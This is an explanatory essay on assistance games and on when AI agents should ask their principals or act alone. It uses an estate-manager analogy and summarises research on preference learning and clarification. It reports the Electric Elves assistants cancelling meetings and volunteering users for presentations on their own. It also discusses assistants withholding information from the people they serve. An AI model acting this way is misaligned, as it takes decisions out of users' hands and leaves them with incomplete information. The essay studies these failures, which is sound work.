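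The agent's list of possible preferences may also omit the true one. If the manager considers only the trees and the view, he may never think of the bats in the hollow trunks, which the owner counts every summer. More evidence won't lead him to a possibility he gave zero probability. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation analyses a robot that tries to improve on a person's orders. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot will keep making some wrong choices indefinitely.

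An agent can also choose badly if it is wrong about how the principal behaves. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the best rewards. Assistants that modeled them as learners generally improved their results, but assistants that assumed they chose near-optimally, with some random error, could leave them worse off than with no help.

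An agent with a strong wrong belief may even misread an attempt to correct him. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place. To build the shape she wants, the person has to put the next block at the side. The other shape can start with a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were working alone, and would choose at random between equally good moves. When she puts a block at the side, it therefore treats this move as twice as likely under the shape she wants. If b is the probability it gave that shape beforehand, the new probability is

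2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.3, this is only about 0.46, so the robot still builds the other shape. The same happens whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. None of her moves will then stop it, since putting a block on top fits only the shape she doesn't want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat her move as a message. A person who wanted the other shape, and knew the robot was watching, would put the block on top to make her goal obvious, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first shape. They prove that, for a class of games in which each goal has its own distinguishing action, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at the start. It also makes the best strategy quick to compute, which is unusual for an assistance game.

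People don't always intend their actions as messages. The owner may have asked for a print of the avenue because she had an empty frame. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation found that a person and a robot who use actions as a code can achieve the best possible results, but can do arbitrarily badly if they use different codes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do, even if it is wrong about why they do it. This helps when the agent is stubbornly wrong about what the owner wants, but helps less when he was right and she only wanted to fill the frame.

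### Helpful assistants that withhold information

A veto also depends on what the principal can see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) prove that even an assistant who shares her goals sometimes has a reason to hide information from her. They count an action as interference if it leaves the human with less information than another action that would have had the same effects on the world.

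An assistant can sometimes inform the principal by leaving something out. Suppose the manager forwards builders' quotations but omits those from builders he knows to be unreliable, and the owner understands this habit. She can then infer from a missing quotation that the builder is unreliable, which she could not learn from the quotation. Emmons and colleagues also prove that some equally good arrangement exists in which the assistant's overall policy doesn't interfere with what the principal observes, so such withholding is never necessary to do well. But that arrangement may require an unnatural code between the two.

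The assistant may also withhold information from the owner to find out what she likes. If she always picks the cheapest roof tile, her choices won't reveal which one she finds least ugly. He could send her samples without prices and see which she picks. If she can tell him what she prefers, he no longer has this reason to hide the prices.

The hardest case is when more information would make the principal choose worse. If she picks well from three quotations but badly from twelve, a manager who wants the best result for her may send only three. Shops and doctors simplify choices for similar reasons, and people are often grateful. But the manager is then deciding how much she can handle, and he could give the same explanation if he left out the other nine to help his cousin.

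Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception. If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what he leaves out, and her beliefs stay accurate on average, though less certain. Real principals seldom know the policy that well. The proofs also assume that the assistant shares the human's goals and acts optimally, and Emmons and colleagues warn that interference by an imperfect assistant may harm her. As a sensible safeguard, he could tell her that he has shortened the list and let her ask for the rest. He would lose little if his reasons for shortening it were good.

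### Learning to work together

In the settings described so far, the principal and the agent mostly have a good model of each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines how they could develop one through practice. In each round, the human has a preference that only she can see and takes an action. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both learn how well the result served her. Her preference can differ from round to round, but the assistant's actions can't affect it.

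The principal and the agent have to work out what the principal's actions should mean and how the agent should respond to them. Even with five possible preferences, five actions for the principal and five responses, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first learning methods that provably do well without checking every pair. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. If that pair would have averaged 0.9 out of 1 per round, the learners' average would approach at least 0.57.

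They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. So even two parties with identical interests can't always find the best way to work together in a reasonable time. The shortfall from the 63% benchmark shrinks slowly. Ignoring smaller terms, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two start with a shared scheme for translating her actions into his strategies.

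These methods rely on the human to calculate a good joint strategy from her past preferences and follow her half of it, which no estate owner is going to do. The manager may also not find out for months, or ever, how well a decision served her. Still, real people could copy the division of labour that the proof depends on, in which the human rarely changes her strategy and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. For example, if the owner requested a photograph in June to mean "keep this", she shouldn't request one in September to mean "look at the state of this".

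## When should the agent ask, and when should it act?

A manager who can't tell why the owner wants a photograph of the lime trees can ask her. Giving her a veto over felling them was worth 30 more than felling them at once, but that figure didn't include the trouble of answering him. If he asked about everything, she would still be making every decision about the estate, and each one would take longer.

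### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the agent can expect a decision to improve if he learns something before making it. To calculate the value of asking the principal a question, he finds the best choice for each possible answer and averages the values of those choices, weighted by the probability of each answer. He then subtracts the expected value of the best choice he could make without asking. If the difference outweighs the downsides of asking, he should ask.

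Suppose the manager thinks the owner would like the drawing room painted the pale green she once admired in a neighbour's house. If he is right, repainting is worth 10 to her. If he is wrong, it is worth −30, because she liked the old wallpaper and nobody makes it any more. Leaving the room alone is worth 0, and a question costs 2. With p as the probability that he is right, his options are worth:

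- painting without asking: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
- asking, and painting only if she says yes: 10p − 2
- leaving the room alone: 0

Asking is better than leaving the room alone when 10p is more than 2, which means p is above 0.2. Painting is better than asking when 40p − 30 is more than 10p − 2, which means p is above 28/30, or about 0.93.

| Chance that he is right | Leave it | Ask first | Paint now | Best choice |
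|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 | Leave it |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 | Ask |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | Paint |

Suppose a right choice gains G, a wrong one loses L and a question costs c. If p is the probability that acting is right, he should ask when p lies between c/G and 1 − c/L. The lower limit depends on what he would miss by doing nothing, and the upper limit depends on what he would lose by making a mistake. If the old wallpaper were easy to replace and L were only 5, he should start painting without asking once p reached 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The lower limit would still be 0.2.

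An answer can be worth more when the agent is less uncertain. At p = 0.5, the manager would leave the room alone if he couldn't ask, and an answer is worth 5. At p = 0.75, he has a better idea of what she wants, but painting and leaving the room alone are equally good bets, and an answer is worth 7.5. This is the maximum here, so he should never ask when the downside of asking is greater than 7.5.

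Thresholds of this kind go back to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which derived them for office software. His program, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and drew the expected utility of each option as a straight line against the probability. The best option at a given probability is the one whose line is highest, and the thresholds are where the lines cross. Asking tends to be best at intermediate probabilities because an unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, while a wanted action is more useful without a question first.

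The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day an email meant, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, the manager could have the plaster repaired and leave the colour for later.

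A fixed rule such as "act when 90% sure" ignores what is at stake. The manager would paint over the irreplaceable wallpaper at 91% confidence, when he should ask first, and would ask about the replaceable wallpaper at 80%, when he should just paint. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it takes the user to answer. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, these agents did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and up to 1.36 utility points better when questions demanded a lot of effort. They didn't need retuning for each task, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the user's effort.

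### When no answer comes

So far the owner has always replied. Suppose she answers only half the manager's messages, and each message costs 2 whether she answers or not. Then an answer has to be worth at least 4 to justify asking, and he should ask only when p is between 0.4 and about 0.87. He also has to decide how long to wait for a reply and what to do if none comes.

Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this problem in 2000, when they let software manage their own meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the project, called Electric Elves. Ten people in a research group each had a software assistant named Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, volunteered the user to give presentations and ordered lunch.

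The first version of Friday learned from examples. It asked its user what to do in each case and whether it should make such decisions alone in future, then derived one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules required it to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself.

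This led to some bad mistakes. Tambe's Friday generalised too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday ran out of time waiting for him and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

A time limit works well when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but when the user's is far better, it leads the agent to make exactly the decisions it should leave to the user. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

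Scerri and his co-authors replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a plan called a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no reply comes, and then decide alone if there is still no reply. To compare plans, Friday used estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user was likely to reply, and how much harm would come from keeping other people waiting or from postponing. On average, users took five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device, so the best plan changed as they moved around. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. The designers also set the penalty for a fourth postponement high enough to rule it out.

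The manager can plan in the same way. Suppose a roofer will hold a price for five days, and the owner has a 50% chance of replying in that time. Her choice of tiles would be worth 100 to her, the manager's would be worth 60 on average, and letting the offer lapse would be worth nothing.

- If he chooses at once, the result is worth 60.
- If he asks and waits for however long she takes, it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50.
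- If he asks and makes the choice himself on the fifth day if she hasn't replied, it is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.
- If he can also pay 5 for another five days when she hasn't replied, and she has the same chance of replying in that time, it is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 − 0.5 × 5 = 87.5.

If he had to commit to either asking or acting, he would act and get 60. Scerri and colleagues also found that getting more time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra days don't help if the person never answers and aren't needed if the person answers quickly.

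Electric Elves users could overrule these calculations. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask in situations where they knew they would always answer. Over seven months the system monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users about half the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. These figures show that people kept using Friday and intervening, but they don't measure how often Friday decided correctly.

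### How a language model can estimate the value of a question

Friday had a short list of possible actions. A language-model assistant may get a request that could mean almost anything. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose a method for this case, called REVOIR. Suppose the owner writes, "My sister is coming in May. Please see to the blue room." REVOIR would handle the message in three steps:

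1. It forms a belief about what she wants. A language model writes down several things she might mean, such as airing the room, repainting it or turning it into a nursery, and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. It simulates answers. The model proposes several questions. For each one, it picks a possible meaning according to the weights, and answers as the owner would if that were what she meant. It then revises the weights and scores the best action it can find. Averaging over simulated answers gives the value of the question.
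3. It compares asking with acting. It subtracts the cost of reading and answering the best question, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting on its present belief. After a real answer, it starts again.

If the manager would do the same work whether the bed was oak or pine, he gains nothing by asking which it is, however little he knows about it. Some other methods would still have him ask, because they choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most or have him keep asking until he is sure enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested both alternatives on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, both were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but required 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

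The household test used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles it had seen. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, partly because it had other users' profiles as examples. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions.

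These are good results for a method that needs no extra training, but REVOIR still missed more than 40% of preferences, and language models simulated the users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. If the manager's plan could change only once he knew both when the sister arrives and how long the painter will take, each question would look worthless on its own, and he would ask neither.

Sometimes the easiest way for an agent to learn what the principal wants is to act and let her correct the result. In a version of the factual test where users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, because it could rely on corrections. The other methods did not adapt in this way. A manager can also use corrections if his first step is easy to undo. For example, he can paint a test patch behind a bookcase and send her a photograph.

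More reasoning alone did not make the models better at asking. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary assistants, the assistants asked for clarification less often. They apparently used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to what they had already assumed the question meant.

### Early questions and late ones

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it later. They used 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs, with three or four models on each of three benchmarks. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. They received it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on how many actions the task normally took. In other runs they had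 it from the start or never received it.

The table gives the results for tasks with an unclear goal. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the goal | Using software tools | Repairing code | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
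| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

In the tool-using tasks, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. Those tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so choosing the wrong approach early could waste most of the attempt. Information about which data to use kept some of its value for longer. The success rate was 0.46 when the agent received this information at 10%, 0.36 when it received it at 50%, and 0.33 without it.

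Gulati and colleagues warn in their paper's summary that asking for clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Their table doesn't support so general a warning. In code repair, learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite a faulty repair. Some code tasks also took only one action, so all five timings coincided, which would shrink the differences between them. The office tasks provide little evidence about timing because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. The samples are also small, with the tool-using figures based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

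The agent should probably ask first about whatever most of the later work depends on. The manager should find out whether the blue room is for a guest or a baby before he orders anything, but he can ask about the curtain rail once the painter has started.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office sessions in which models could ask for the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had something missing, so asking in half the sessions isn't obviously excessive, although the researchers describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. Its questions don't seem to have helped much. It succeeded in 3% of sessions, while Claude succeeded in 11% with far fewer questions, but other differences between the models may explain that gap. All three models are about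 a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### The principal's attention is shared

The owner may also be hearing from her solicitor and her accountant, who have to wait while she spends an hour on paint. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents, each of which lacks one piece of information. An agent can ask the person, search old records, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

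An agent with no other work should search until enough searches have failed, and then ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner named her favourite green in her old letters, and an hour's search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first hour has a 30% chance of success. The second has a 21% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 14% chance if both fail, because each failure makes it more likely that the letters don't mention the colour. In an example with these probabilities, Wang and colleagues calculate that the agent should ask at once if interrupting the person is 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, after one failed search if it is three times as bad, and after three failed searches if it is eight times as bad.

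An agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do. If the manager still has to prepare the walls, he can do that while he waits for her reply, but not while he searches the letters. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person would have to answer a question from 50% to 75%. Letting an agent withdraw a question when it finds the answer itself can have the same effect, because asking early becomes less of a commitment. In another example, this option raised the chance that the person would have to answer by the same amount, even though it slightly reduced the total cost. An agent that asks less often is therefore not necessarily making better use of the principal's time.

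Which question the person should answer first depends on what else is waiting. In another example, one task is urgent, but its missing information is probably in the records. A second task is less urgent, but its missing information probably isn't in the records. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent task's question first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer the second task's question first, because the agent working on the urgent task will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third.

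Wang and colleagues price this congestion as the extra cost two tasks incur because they share one person. Across 864 small simulated cases, a policy using these prices had average costs 18% to 31% lower than three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of that reduction comes from weighing costs and benefits, since a policy that did this for each task separately and ignored congestion had average costs only about 1% higher than theirs. The difference grew to 12% when 48 tasks shared one person, so the price matters mainly for someone who oversees many agents.

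The agents in this model never act on a guess, so the model can't show when an agent should ask and when it should act. But its price for attention can be added to the cost of asking in the drawing room example. If a question about paint keeps the solicitor waiting for two days, and each day costs the owner 1.5, the question costs 5 instead of 2. The manager should then ask only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83.

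### Fewer and better questions

An agent can also get more out of each question. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to clarify requests for pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked, and the model earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from better questions and not simply from better guessing.

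The researchers then tested it with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the resulting pictures were closer to the photographs. However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so the exchanges contained more words overall. Counting questions would therefore exaggerate the effort saved, and the time saved is probably a better measure.

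Pranav M R and colleagues point out that their participants had a fixed target in front of them. The owner has no photograph of the finished blue room, and she may not yet have an answer.

### Asking too much or guessing in silence

In the drawing-room example, a needless question loses at most 2 and a wrong guess loses 30, so overconfidence does much more harm than excessive doubt. Suppose the manager thinks he is 95% likely to be right but is really right 80% of the time. He paints without asking, which is worth 2 on average, when asking would have been worth 6, so he loses 4. If he instead thinks he is 80% likely to be right when the truth is 95%, he asks and gets 7.5 on average instead of 8, a loss of only 0.5.

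When mistakes cost little, underconfidence can be worse than overconfidence. If a wrong colour costs only 5, a manager who thinks he is 80% likely to be right when the truth is 50% loses 0.5 on average by painting instead of asking. One who thinks he is 50% likely to be right when the truth is 80% loses 1 on average by asking instead of painting.

Asking about everything can also make the important questions less useful. The twentieth question in a day probably burdens the owner more than the first, and by then she may be approving the agent's proposals without reading them, while he takes her replies as permission. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar complaint, that an agent can complete a task correctly and still frustrate its user by asking for too many confirmations. The study simulated users who differed in, for example, how often they wanted to confirm a step.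 Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring, so the study is better evidence that agents can adapt than of how much real people mind being asked.

A principal notices every unnecessary question, but may not discover a bad guess until she comes home. A manager who goes by her complaints will therefore tend to ask too little. He can correct for this by sending her a monthly list of what he decided without her, with a line of explanation for each item. She could read it in a few minutes and reverse whatever is still reversible. He could include questions that can wait, but he should telephone about urgent ones, such as what the blue room is for when the builder is arriving on Monday.

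## What if the principal does not yet know what they want?

In March the owner writes that the garden looks dull and asks for "more colour". The manager asks which colours she wants, and she says she isn't sure, perhaps something cheerful.

She may have some preferences that she hasn't mentioned. If she can't bear orange, for example, she will say so as soon as he asks about it. But she has never considered whether she wants the colour in spring or in autumn, or in one bold mass or scattered about. Asking about these can't reveal a preference, because she doesn't have one yet. She will probably form one only when she sees what the choices look like.

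*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models a person working with an AI assistant who can at first state only a few broad wishes. Each wish has more specific versions that she would recognise as hers if she saw them. Someone who asks for a poem about an animal might read a draft about a dog and realise that she wants the poem to be about a pet. Only then can another draft help her realise that she wants a cat. Before that, she can't answer "What kind of pet?", but she can answer "Would you like a cat?" because the question gives her an example to consider.

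When the manager calculated the value of asking about the drawing room, he assumed that the owner's answer would be right. But if she has no view yet, she may still answer out of politeness or because she feels she ought to have one. If she says "cheerful" and he takes it as an order for marigolds, he may do worse than if she had never replied, because he will stop trying to find out what she would like.

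### Preferences that depend on the comparison

Psychologists have long argued that people partly construct their preferences while choosing. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which 202 American students said how much they would pay for CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound. Some priced both players side by side, while others saw and priced only one. In half of the conditions, students also saw the usual range of distortion ratings, from 0.002% to 0.012%.

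| What students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the usual range | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound, but those who saw only one offered more for the 20-disc player. Hsee and his co-authors attribute this to how easy each feature is to judge on its own. Most people can tell that 20 discs is a lot, but few know whether 0.01% distortion is bad without something to compare it with. Telling students the range removed the reversal.

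So the students did care about sound, but couldn't apply that concern to a number on its own. This limited kind of preference construction leaves room for lasting tastes, and *Preference construction and preference stability*, a contribution to a debate about how far choosing creates preferences, argues that the two are compatible. It adds that context can affect how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it.

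The evidence has held up fairly well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated related experiments that Hsee published in 1998. One compared 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled small cup with 8 ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the summary of a conference talk about the replication, reports that people who saw one option at a time again tended to value the smaller one more. When people saw both, their preference for the larger one was weaker than in the original studies, and close to zero in one experiment. The summary suggests that Hsee's explanation may therefore be wrong, even though judging an option alone seems to distort people's choices.

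### Examples, explanations and a trial border

People need different kinds of help to fill different gaps in their preferences. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) borrows economists' classification of product features. Buyers can state a preference about some features, such as price or size, when asked. They need to see examples to form a preference about others, and they need a technical explanation for a third group, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

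In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on one list of difficult features for everybody. However, the study counted any written preference as a success and didn't check whether people still held that preference a week later or liked the sweater it led to.

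The manager can ask the owner what she wants to spend on the garden, but he has to explain that a plant she admires would spread into the neighbour's field. If he tells her that a salvia flowers for fourteen weeks, he should add that most plants in her borders flower for only four, so that she knows fourteen is long.

For the colours, he plants a border near the terrace in three strips: one scarlet and orange, one pale pink and blue, and one that stays mostly green until purple asters open in late September. He sends her photographs every fortnight. She loves the scarlet in June but finds it tiring by August. In October, when the rest of the garden has gone brown, she writes that the asters are what she wanted all along. They had both thought her complaint was about colour, but it was about the autumn.

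A trial can be worthwhile even if it is slow and doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose the manager thinks the owner is equally likely to prefer each of the three schemes. Planting the whole garden in the right one is worth 90 to her, and planting it in either of the others is worth 0. If he picks one now, the expected value is 30. A question doesn't improve on that if she can't answer it. The trial border costs 10, and waiting a year to plant the rest costs another 15. If the trial shows him the right scheme with probability q, and he otherwise picks at random, it is worth

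90q + 30(1 − q) − 25 = 60q + 5.

This is more than 30 when q is above 25/60, or about 0.42. A trial that settled the matter two times in three would be worth 45.

A trial may still mislead her, because she compares three strips side by side but will later live with one scheme and nothing to compare it with. The same change reversed the students' prices. The manager can reduce the risk by also photographing each strip on its own, though photographs leave out the scent and the bees. Some decisions can't be tried on a small scale, but he can often find a reversible step that resembles them. Before selling a field that she looks out over, for example, he can rent it out for one season and find out whether she minds the tenant's polytunnels.

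### Helping someone who is still learning

Once the trials begin, the manager has to interpret what the owner asks for while her taste is still developing. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2019), models this situation. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown average payoffs, and has to balance trying new arms against using the best one found so far. Chan and colleagues add a helper. Each round has three steps:

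1. The person asks for an option, based on how much she enjoyed the earlier ones.
2. The helper sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. She experiences the result. The helper never finds out directly how much she enjoyed it.

If the principal already knows what she likes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, helping her is easy. The helper can give her whatever she has asked for most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that this rule's expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. They also prove that the rule can fail permanently when she is still learning what she likes.

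Suppose lavender reliably gives the owner 0.6 units of pleasure a season. Dahlias give her 1 in a good season and 0 in a bad one, and four seasons in five are good, so they average 0.8. She tries dahlias first, and slugs eat them, so her observed average for dahlias is 0. She then asks for lavender, and keeps asking for it because it never disappoints her. A manager who counts her requests concludes that she has a settled preference for lavender and plants it every year. She loses 0.2 a season on average, and neither of them finds out because they never try dahlias again.

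A better helper sometimes plants the other option anyway, but less often over time. If the person most often asks for whatever has pleased her most on average so far, this is enough to make the share of poor choices shrink towards zero.

Chan and colleagues then simulated 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. They paired five kinds of learner with helpers. The table shows how much each learner's total reward rose or fell compared with having no help.

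| How the person chooses | Helper models how she learns | Helper assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options she is unsure about, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

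Only the fourth row shows a gain from assuming that she already knew her own taste. Researchers have used that row's rule to model how people behave in such tasks, so this assumption may do less harm with real people than the other rows suggest. Knowing that someone is learning is also not enough, because helpers that assumed the wrong kind of learner often made things worse too, though usually by less.

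The person who switches after every failure learns badly on her own because she abandons good options after one disappointment. She is also the easiest to help, since the helper can tell from each request whether she liked the last option. Chan and colleagues prove that, with this information, a helper can do as well as the best possible player who sees every reward. The owner could make the manager's work much easier by replying "keep" or "change" to each photograph, even if she replied hastily.

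In another version, the helper moved first and could either choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained helper tried the options for her, watched what she chose, then settled on the one she seemed to like best. When it assumed that she already knew her own taste, it skipped the trial step. All of these results come from simulated learners in a setting where one round doesn't affect the next. In a real garden border, earlier choices carry over because last year's bulbs are still in the ground.

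When the principal is exploring, the agent learns less from an acceptance than from a refusal. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts any suggestion unless she already knows of a clearly better option. A system that sees only her acceptances and refusals can still find her favourite, but more slowly than one that also sees how much she enjoyed each suggestion. Ignoring constants, cutting the chance of error from 10% to 1% takes the first system ten times as many suggestions and the second twice as many. If the owner says "fine" to a tray of pansies, the manager has learned only that she doesn't yet know of anything clearly better.

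Experiments also suggest that people's tastes are not fixed. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu and Zhou (2023) had people rate comics from several categories, one after another. They found that people's enjoyment of the categories changed during the experiment, whereas standard methods assume it stays constant.

### How well AI agents cope

*ACCORD* (2026) tests whether AI agents can handle preferences that emerge or change during a task. In its 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, a language model plays the user. The agents were Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29.1% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. All five models were released in 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

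The scenarios mix four kinds of preference. The table gives Claude's average score for each kind under an ordinary prompt, where 1 means full satisfaction.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | A shoe size the user hasn't mentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible and unstated | Would like a non-GMO powder, but could do without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Wants strawberry, which isn't available, and would settle for vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 |
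| Triggered | Wants carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe after hearing that they exist | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The flexible preferences score highest partly because the agent gets some credit even when it misses them. In shopping, triggered preferences were the hardest for every model by a wide margin. The paper says they were also the hardest in travel, but in its own figures three of the five models, including Claude, scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences there.

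The shopping result also needs some caution, because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences, and some of those seem implausible. In one, the user wants protein powder in a pack of exactly 19 servings, but says so only if the agent mentions that number. An agent may therefore score low because it doesn't recite every detail of a product, which isn't always a fault.

Telling the agents to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. Claude's rate of complete success rose from 25.7% to 29.1% in shopping but fell from 21% to 19% in travel. Llama asked so many questions in the travel tasks that it often ran out of turns, and the share it finished fell from 96% to 23%.

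Saracay and colleagues' benchmark, CoShop, distinguishes failing to find things from failing to help people know what they want. An agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by that point. The pair succeeds if she picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

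Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but when it had to help the shopper form them, the pair succeeded 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 and its shoppers succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The best result in any category was GPT-5.2's 56% for clothes. There, its five recommendations included the right item 65% of the time, so some shoppers were shown the right item and chose another.

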